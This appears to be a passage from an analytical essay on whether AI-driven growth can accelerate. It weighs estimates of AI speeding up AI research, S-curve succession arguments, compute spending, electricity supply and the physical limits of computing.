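Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks its result is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she uses the doubled pace to estimate how much faster researchers must be working.

Capability grows with both training compute and algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute has not sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between fourfold and ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up in labor has to keep growing just to hold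 the new pace. She settles on a labor speed-up of about tenfold, with great uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

She argues that such gains could compound very quickly, but her numbers do not show that they will. If labor has a weight of one half, a tenfold speed-up raises research effort 3.2-fold. Spread over the 16 or more ECI points since early 2025, that makes u at most about 7%, still only about half the 15% threshold. As before, an average can hide a steep recent rise, and a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would lower the threshold. But the calculation shows how Anthropic could be moving at twice its old pace with a loop that cannot yet sustain acceleration on its own.

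The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop sustains itself only if its three links multiply to more than 1. His estimate implies a product of 0.1 to 0.2, so each ECI point would raise research effort by about 1.5% to 3%.

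Cunningham and colleagues' 9% gives a product of 0.56, so by their calculation the loop needs to be only 1.8 times as strong to produce an explosion. Most of the gap could come from the treatment of u. Anthropic's fourfold gain, with a weight of one third on labor, gives a loop with about a fifth of the strength needed. A gain of 1.4 times, the low end of METR's survey, gives about a seventh, even with full weight on labor. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable reading of weak data, but so are figures several times more favourable to an explosion.

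He also argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra makes nearly the same point about the speed-up that Anthropic needs to maintain its current rate of progress. They disagree mainly about whether better AI will speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it.

Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the measured trends, but he published on 27 September, and METR's later analysis of Anthropic's unreleased models has weakened this part of his case. A trend line through public models can miss a recent change of pace, and any line fitted to several years of data mostly reflects the period before agents did much research. The steeper line in METR's chart also calls for caution, because it covers only one year. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly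 underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

Better data on u would help settle the matter more than further curve fitting. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra AI capability raises researchers' productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each team improves its algorithms with the same computing power. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic and OpenAI already collect some of these figures, and METR has seen part of Anthropic's.

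## Whether new technologies can take over when old ones mature

AI's recent progress depends on a few methods, such as large-scale training and reinforcement learning, and most methods eventually run out of room for improvement. A single technology typically follows an S-curve, improving slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, then slowly again as the design nears its limits. Growth can continue beyond that point only if another technology takes over.

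### Kurzweil's succession of approaches

According to Kurzweil, each approach to a problem provides exponential growth until people exhaust its potential, and then they switch to a different one. Computing had gone through five approaches by 2001: electromechanical calculators like those used for the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. A speaker in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) says that engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then transistors, which work on a different principle, took over.

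On this view, the end of Moore's law is only the end of the fifth S-curve. Kurzweil's 2005 book adds the stronger claim that each S-curve is steeper than the last, which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises as a "cascade of S-curves".

### How S-curves add up

Suppose performance starts at 1, and every ten years a new technology matures at a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one. Performance reaches 10 in year 10, 100 in year 20 and 10,000 in year 40. Each technology levels off, but performance across the series grows exponentially, doubling every three years on average. The table compares this series with three others.

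| Ceiling of each new technology | Time between technologies | Performance after four technologies | Average doubling time, first and fourth technology | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 higher than the last | 10 years | 40 in year 40 | 3 and 24 years | Slowing |
| 10 times the last | 10 years | 10,000 in year 40 | 3 and 3 years | Exponential |
| 10 times the last | 10 years at first, then 30% shorter each time | 10,000 in year 25 | 3 and 1 years | Superexponential, infinite in year 33 |
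| 10, 20, 40, then 80 times the last | 10 years | 640,000 in year 40 | 3 and 1.6 years | Superexponential, finite at every date |

Replacing mature technologies can therefore keep growth going without speeding it up. Growth accelerates only if each new technology arrives after a shorter wait than the last one or multiplies performance by more. Better tools might shorten the search for a successor, but the search could also get harder.

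Computing's five approaches do not clearly show either pattern. In Nordhaus's figures, the doubling time was 1.5 years when vacuum tubes dominated, and it fell from 3.2 years to 0.9 with integrated circuits. The pace therefore changed more within the integrated-circuit period than between that period and the vacuum-tube one.

A successor may also replace only part of what the old technology did. For example, chips with several cores took over from ever faster single processors, but they helped with only some kinds of work.

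### The record of particle accelerators

Particle accelerators once looked like an excellent example of new technologies taking over from mature ones. Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, describes a chart of their energy that Enrico Fermi first presented in 1954. Each design improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling, and then physicists introduced another. In the 60 years after 1930, energy rose by a factor of ten billion, doubling about every 1.8 years.

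That factor depends on the chart's practice of rating a collider by the energy a single beam would need to produce the same effect on a stationary target. The single beam would need far more energy because most of it would go into pushing the debris forward, whereas nearly all the energy of two beams that meet head on can go into making new particles. The energy of the particles themselves rose only about ten-million-fold.

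Growth has since fallen far behind the old trend. The Tevatron, near Chicago, collided particles at 1.8 trillion electron volts (TeV) in the late 1980s, and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, reached 13.6 TeV in 2022. The chart's measure rises with the square of the collision energy, so it grew 57-fold in about 35 years. At the earlier rate, it would have grown nearly 700,000-fold.

Money was a large part of the reason. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a 40 TeV collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, after its estimated cost had more than doubled. CERN has proposed a successor to its present collider, in a tunnel about 91 kilometres long, but the new machine would not collide protons until around the 2070s. Plasma accelerators, a different approach, have brought electrons to about 0.01 TeV in less than a metre, but nobody has yet built a collider with them.

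Ekers cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who thought that when a field reaches a ceiling, either its progress becomes erratic, the field dies out, or a new technology or way of organising the work starts another period of growth. Reorganisation had helped physics and astronomy for decades, as projects too expensive for one institute moved to national laboratories and then to international ones, but an international project has no larger sponsor to turn to.

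Radio telescopes did better, at least until 2009. Their sensitivity had risen 100,000-fold since 1940, and astronomers had got past one ceiling by replacing huge single dishes with arrays of smaller ones. Ekers concludes that every active field must still be growing exponentially because the others have died out, though he calls this conclusion rather simplified. Particle physics is now a counterexample, since it is still active although accelerator energies have fallen behind the exponential trend. But if fields that find no successor disappear, as his reasoning implies, a list of today's successful technologies will make successors look more reliable than they are.

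### Modis's larger S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, agrees that technologies replace one another, but argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that their S-curves add up to a larger one, which also levels off. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form an S-curve. But the number of stable elements was finite from the start, so the example cannot show that computing has a limit too.

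Modis interprets faster product replacement as a sign that a technology is maturing, whereas Kurzweil would take it as evidence of acceleration. In Modis's model, products last longest when the technology is halfway up its overall growth curve. By the time new products last only 30% as long as those did, the technology has reached about 87% of its ceiling.

Several of Modis's forecasts from this method have failed:

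- **Windows.** Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, and the next two versions had shorter runs, so he expected the series to be exhausted by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.
- **Transistors.** He expected the number on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson, the 2012 processor he used as a check, had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100, admittedly a different kind of chip, had 80 billion ten years later.
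- **The internet.** He put the ceiling outside the United States and the European Union at 33% of people, until poorer countries had built more infrastructure. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online.

### Counting milestones

Modis made his best-known argument in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He merged 302 dates from 13 lists of great events into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap brought twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap.

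Modis fitted two curves to the change per milestone. In the first, change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, so each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth in calendar time, because the successive gaps (13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0 and so on) add up to only about 25 years. The second is a bell curve, the slope of a logistic, which peaked around 1990. It fitted slightly better, but in *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) concedes that the data are too uncertain to take either fit seriously.

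The first curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* points out that none appeared. The bell curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, ten years early. He refitted the bell curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, and it now predicts the next one around 2050.

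The data still show no slowdown. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) puts 46 years between the milestone for nuclear energy and the transistor and the one for the internet, and 28 years between the internet and AI, the shortest gap of all. The curve declines only in its future portion. The method also cannot measure AI yet, because a milestone's size depends on when the next one arrives. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less change than the internet, but Modis (2026) expects it to add more.

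A more basic objection is that the choice of milestones creates the pattern. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether such trends come from connecting arbitrarily chosen events. If important events happened at a steady rate, but a historian listed three from the past century, three from the nine centuries before it and three from the nine thousand years before that, the gaps between listed events would shrink about tenfold from each period to the next. The list would then point to a singularity at roughly the date of writing. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin would have had to pick more events from his own century than later historians pick from it, which seems likely.

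Modis himself raised this possibility in 2012 and thought fading memory could explain the whole pattern. He also admits that two of his original lists were not independent of the others and that one came from a biology class assignment. For the 2025 paper he added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, after checking and editing them. In 2012 he was doubtful when someone proposed Facebook as a milestone, but his latest list includes social media alongside AI.

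*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the same milestones as points on a hyperbola that leads to a singularity. Since the milestones can support both a singularity and a slowdown, they are poor evidence for either.

### Innovation cycles in cities

Kurzweil thinks new technologies will arrive faster because better tools help to create them. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues argued in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007) that they must arrive faster if growing cities are to avoid collapse. They found that wages, patents and economic output grow faster than a city's population. With a typical exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much. In simple form, their growth equation is

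dN/dt = aN^β − bN

N is the population, the first term is the growth that the city's output can support, and the second subtracts what is needed to maintain the people already there. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough, the first term outgrows the second and N reaches infinity at a finite date. In practice, resources would run out before this singularity and the city would shrink, unless a major innovation started a new cycle. Ignoring maintenance, the time to the singularity is proportional to N^(1−β), so a city that begins a cycle ten times as large reaches it in 71% of the time. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that innovations must come at ever shorter intervals, and they found successively shorter surges of growth in New York's population.

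This conclusion does not follow from the equation alone. If a, b and β stay the same, the city stays on the same curve and reaches the singularity on the same date. An innovation can postpone the singularity only by changing one of these constants, and the new date depends on the size of the change. If maintenance takes no resources, the time left is 1/((β − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. At 2% a year and β = 1.15, that is 333 years, however large the city is. If each innovation brought growth back to 2%, innovations at regular intervals could postpone the singularity forever.

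Critics also dispute the exponent. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Cosma Shalizi, 2011) found that other curves fitted the data on American cities about as well, and that the mix of industries explained much of the apparent effect of size. *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (Elsa Arcaute and colleagues, 2015) found that exponents for England and Wales depended on where city boundaries were drawn, and that many were close to 1. If β is 1 or less, the equation has no singularity. *From Global Scaling to the Dynamics of Individual Cities* (Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy, 2018) found that traffic delays in individual American cities did not grow over time in the way that a comparison between large and small cities would suggest. The growth equation needs an exponent that holds for one city over time, but the original estimates mostly compare different cities.

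### Why early data rarely reveal a ceiling

A logistic process that starts out growing 10% a year is still growing 9% a year when it reaches 10% of its ceiling. Extending the initial exponential to that point gives a value only 11% too high. Modis thinks most people would notice the difference at 13% of the ceiling, when the exponential is 15% too high.

That assumes the observer knows the original growth rate. In practice the observer has to estimate it from the same data, and a slightly lower rate can hide the ceiling. The earlier logistic curve starts at 1, grows at first by 10% a year and has a ceiling of 100. For the first 20 years, an exponential growing at 9.7% a year stays within 1.5% of it. Few of the records discussed so far are precise enough to distinguish the two curves. Extending the exponential gives a good forecast for a few years, but not for long-range planning. It is 3%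 too high in year 25, 36% too high in year 40 and more than four times the logistic value in year 60.

Fitting an S-curve instead does not solve the problem, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Modis fitted one to world population since 1900 and got a ceiling of about 9 billion, which the United Nations now expects the population to pass before 2040. When he fitted the past two thousand years, he got 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. However, he also writes that population had reached 23% of this ceiling, which would put the ceiling at about 26 billion. Even using the lower figure, changing only the starting date nearly tripled the ceiling.

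Modis tries to get round this with the rule of thumb that growth seriously affects society only after it reaches about 10% of its ceiling. He compares it to a tree seedling, which rabbits can still eat until it reaches a tenth of its final height. A trend that is already changing society would then have roughly a tenfold rise left. But computing was surely changing society by 1995, and computing per dollar has since risen tens of thousands of times, according to measurements by Nordhaus and by Coyle and Hampton.

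Even a correct ceiling applies only to the technology that produced the data. In 1940, a forecaster could have learned nothing about transistors from a perfect fit to the record of vacuum tubes. Forecasting more than a few years ahead requires evidence from outside the growth curve, such as how far physics allows a device to improve, whether a working successor already exists and who could pay to develop it.

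## Energy, money and the physical limits of computing

Computing needs money, factories and electricity, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can do. Money and chips could become the binding limits on AI within a few years, although the laws of physics allow far more growth.

### How long spending can keep up

AI developers have increased the amount of computing used in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending must rise 3.1- to 3.8-fold a year to sustain that pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the whole industry's investment in chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

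The table shows how soon this growth would reach the limit set by the size of the world economy, assumed to be $120 trillion a year. The $50 billion figure is what OpenAI's president said the company would spend on computing in 2026. The cost of a single training run is an assumption.

| What keeps growing | Cost in 2026 | Years until 1% of world output | Years until 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $1 billion | 5–6 | 7–8 |
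| One company's computing | $50 billion | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| The whole industry's investment | $1 trillion | under 1 | about 2 |

The first row is the least realistic, because final training runs use only a small part of research computing and cannot grow for long unless the rest of the budget grows too. On the second row's figures, one company would need 1% of world output by about 2029 and 10% by about 2031. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so 10% would be more than a third of all investment.

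Leading companies can delay the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI concludes that continued fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

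Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training compute will also grow more slowly once training runs stop getting longer. Runs have been lengthening by about 40% a year. Without that, the same build-up of hardware would increase training compute only 2.9- to 3.6-fold a year.

Chip production may fall behind even when money is available. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency describes a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

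### The loop from revenue to chips

AI companies can pay for some of this growth themselves, through the loop in which better models bring in revenue to buy more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to rent computing power from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

The maximum speed of this loop depends on how much the chips earn. Suppose a company reinvests all the earnings from its chips, after running costs, once a year. Its spending can grow 3.1-fold a year only if each dollar of chips earns about $2.10 within the year. If each dollar earns 50 cents, spending grows 1.5-fold and computing capacity grows about twofold, because chips also get cheaper. Outside investors would then have to supply the rest of the money needed for 3.1-fold growth.

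If the return is constant, growth is exponential and the feedback exponent is 1. The loop accelerates by itself only if the return rises as chips become more plentiful. Usually a good becomes less valuable as its supply grows, but better models can make the same chip more useful. In 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, even though the world had far more AI chips. This is evidence that demand was growing faster than supply, though a temporary shortage could also have raised the price.

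According to the IEA, data centres now cost too much for companies to fund from their own resources, so the pace of construction depends on how financial markets judge the likely returns. The agency reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to increase that by 75% in 2026. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out, according to Epoch AI.

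In the long run, the feedback loop has to include the whole economy. If AI investment levels off at 10% of world output and the economy grows by 3% a year, purchases of computing grow by only about 34% a year. They could keep growing faster than that only if AI raised economic output enough to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues list economic growth, power and capital among the possible constraints on future computing.

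### What a slowdown in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower growth in computing would affect METR's task-length measure. In their model, computing helps twice. It trains larger models, and it runs the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by γ%, then

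growth rate of task length = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing

where λ/β is again the returns to research. Because γ and λ/β are constants, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of task length.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. A single value of γ accounted for about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had split computing between model size and training data. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, so a slowdown could be worse than the formula implies.

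They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which its computing power follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under these forecasts, models would first reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

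These dates are probably too late, because they are based on task length doubling every seven months, and by mid-2026 it was doubling roughly every four. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates. Under that rule, if growth in computing fell from fourfold a year to 1.34-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 19 months.

The rule also makes the strict assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, more or better AI researchers add nothing without more chips, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start. If AI labour can partly replace computing, progress would slow less than the rule predicts.

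### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total. Their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by about 50%, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

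The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per unit of power improved by about 43% a year. This is close to the separate finding that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

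Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts (GW) by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The IEA's 2030 forecast for all the world's data centres is equivalent to an average of only 108 GW. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even if much of the equipment runs below full power. They differ mainly because Ostrovsky extends the trend, while the IEA allows for shortages of turbines, transformers and grid connections.

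Ostrovsky still thinks the United States will probably find the power, because electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford generators. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. The existing grid could also free up 76 GW for data centres if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at times of peak demand.

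The IEA is more cautious about on-site generation. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building. A reliable on-site plant also needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses. These obstacles can delay individual projects by years, but they do not set a fixed limit.

The world's whole electricity supply is a higher limit. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*, which is an average of about 3,300 GW. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of that year. If that capacity doubled every year, it would equal the present world supply in just under seven years. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that the supply itself will grow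 by only 3.6% a year, and at that rate it would take about 20 years to double.

### How much better present chips can get

More efficient chips can do more work with the same electricity. Almost all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this technology can go by adding up the energy that one calculation needs:

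energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

Chips use energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Voltage once fell with every generation of chips, but it has stayed at around 0.7 volts since that scaling ended. Ho and colleagues estimate that the lowest practical voltage is 0.1 volts. Because the energy needed to charge the wires depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage that far would cut this energy 49-fold. Shorter wires and simpler circuits would reduce energy use further.

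Drawing random values from a plausible range for each quantity gave a central estimate that CMOS could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Nvidia's B200 has already achieved a little of this gain. It is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but draws up to 1,000 watts instead of 700, so it is about 1.6 times as efficient, which leaves a possible further improvement of roughly 130-fold.

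If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 16 years, until around 2038. But training compute that grows fourfold a year rises 256-fold in four years, so efficiency gains can cover just a small part of that growth.

The limit on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing per dollar would rise only 11-fold. If they also achieved the full 207-fold gain in efficiency, it would rise about 2,200-fold, as long as electricity prices stayed the same.

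Ho and colleagues estimated the limit of CMOS technology only. They left out optical and analogue computing, carbon nanotubes, chips that calculate inside their memory, and circuits that recover their energy instead of losing it as heat. A successor to CMOS could exceed their limit, as transistors exceeded the limits of vacuum tubes.

### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

Any successor that erases information faces a limit from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least

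E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but their ranges are much too wide for this to matter.)

Switching a logic gate on a modern chip takes between about 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. A practical chip could not reach that minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping bits stored with so little energy. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times the minimum.

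Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its input can always be worked out from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps, which lose no information. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything.

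In principle, a reversible computer could use arbitrarily little energy per step. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes how such a machine takes energy from a store for each operation and returns it afterwards. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. These circuits need extra memory and extra steps, and they usually run more slowly, because circuits recover more of their energy when they switch slowly. A real machine would still give off some heat, because correcting errors requires erasing bits.

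### The most that matter can compute

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. From this, Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer using all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the machine into many parallel processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

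Nobody is likely to build this computer. Its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is less extreme. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If each calculation counts as 1,000 simple operations, and the chip with its casing weighs about a kilogram, today's hardware performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second per kilogram. Ordinary matter could then compute about 10²² times as fast, although getting data in and out of the machine would be a severe problem.

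### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. The model contains positive feedback because factories produce the machinery for more factories. But as the best ores and fuels run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting the rest, until too little capital is left to replace worn-out machinery. In the model's standard run, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century and then collapses, and population falls later.

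The book also shows why larger reserves of a resource last surprisingly little longer when use keeps growing. The chromium reserves known in 1972 would have lasted 420 years at that year's rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. With the same growth, reserves five times as large would have lasted 154 years.

Graham Turner found in 2008 that the first thirty years of data had followed the model's standard run quite closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from an updated version. The best fits were a run with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and a run with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. The scenarios had barely separated by then, so the data could not show which future was more likely. A good match during the growth phase is only weak evidence for a later collapse, just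 as it is hard to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from early data.

Economists objected from the start that World3 had no prices and too little technological progress. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more or find a substitute. The objection is strongest for individual metals and weaker for energy, because every activity needs energy and recycling it is physically impossible.

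### Waste heat

The physicist Tom Murphy argued in 2011 that energy use cannot keep growing on Earth even if fuel is unlimited. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a planet that produces more heat warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the atmosphere keeps trapping the same share of heat, the average surface temperature is

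T = 288 × (1 + P/121,000)^(1/4)

in kelvin, where P is human energy use in terawatts. Murphy assumed growth of 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate and convenient because it means a tenfold rise each century.

| Energy use compared with today | Years from now | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 180 | 0.7°C |
| 250 times | 240 | 3°C |
| 6,000 times | 380 | 54°C |
| 11,000 times | 410 | 85°C, to the boiling point of water |

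Solar power on the ground mostly avoids the problem, because the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But it cannot supply more than the sunlight that arrives, which is about 6,000 times present energy use. Industry in space could use far more, up to the Sun's entire output, which is about 19 trillion times present use. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that limit in about 1,350 years.

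### Growth without more energy

The usual reply is that economic value can grow faster than energy use. A better medicine or film may take no more energy to make than a worse one, and rich countries have long produced more value from each unit of energy. AI is an extreme example, as the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would add only 1–4% to world energy demand by 2035, because most of the gains would come in office work and other services that need little energy.

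Murphy accepts that the economy can grow for some time without using more energy, but not forever. Suppose energy use and energy prices stay constant while the economy grows by 3% a year. If energy accounts for 10% of spending today, it falls to 0.5% after a century and 0.03% after two. A person with a tiny fraction of the world's income could then buy the whole energy supply. Murphy considers this absurd because nobody can live without energy. Its price would rise, and the cost would slow growth in everything else.

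This is the weak-link argument applied to energy, so the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily other things can replace energy. Suppose everything except energy becomes infinitely productive, while energy supply and energy efficiency stay fixed. Output can then rise only tenfold by Jones and Tonetti's formula if energy is 10% of costs and σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Nobody can measure σ under such conditions, and it may differ greatly between growing food and writing software.

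AI's record gives some support to both sides. Energy use per task fell very fast, but AI data centres still used about 50% more electricity in 2025 because people gave them more tasks, and more demanding ones. Value can grow faster than energy use, but so far energy use has kept growing too.

### Converting the gaps into doublings

All these ceilings can be put on the same scale by counting how many times a quantity can double before it reaches them.

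| Ceiling | Increase left | Doublings | Assumed growth | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment at 10% of world output | 12-fold | 3.6 | 70% a year | 5 |
| AI using as much power as the present world electricity supply | 109-fold | 6.8 | doubles every year | 7 |
| Energy efficiency of CMOS, from the H100 | 207-fold | 7.7 | 40% a year | 16 |
| Waste heat that boils water | 11,000-fold | 13.4 | 2.3% a year | 410 |
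| Landauer's limit, per switch | 35,000- to 35-million-fold | 15–25 | 40% a year | 31–52 |
| Computing with a kilogram of ordinary matter | 10²²-fold | 73 | doubles every two years | 146 |
| Lloyd's ultimate computer | 5 × 10³²-fold | 109 | doubles every two years | 217 |

A definite limit can therefore still leave room for enormous change. Even the 7.7 doublings left in CMOS would let a data centre do 207 times as much work with the same power. Exponential growth must end because the universe is finite, but we cannot tell from that alone whether it will end after four doublings or a hundred.

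The date at which growth would reach a physical limit also depends on how long each doubling takes. At 2.3% growth a year, the 13.4 doublings before waste heat boils water take 410 years. They would take about 103 years if the first doubling still took 30 years but each later one took 71% as long as the one before, as happens when p is 1.5. Under the same rule, a process that first doubled in two years would complete all 73 doublings to Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter in less than seven years.

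Growth can also slow long before it nears a physical limit, as it did for particle accelerators when money ran short. Money is also the nearest limit in the table.
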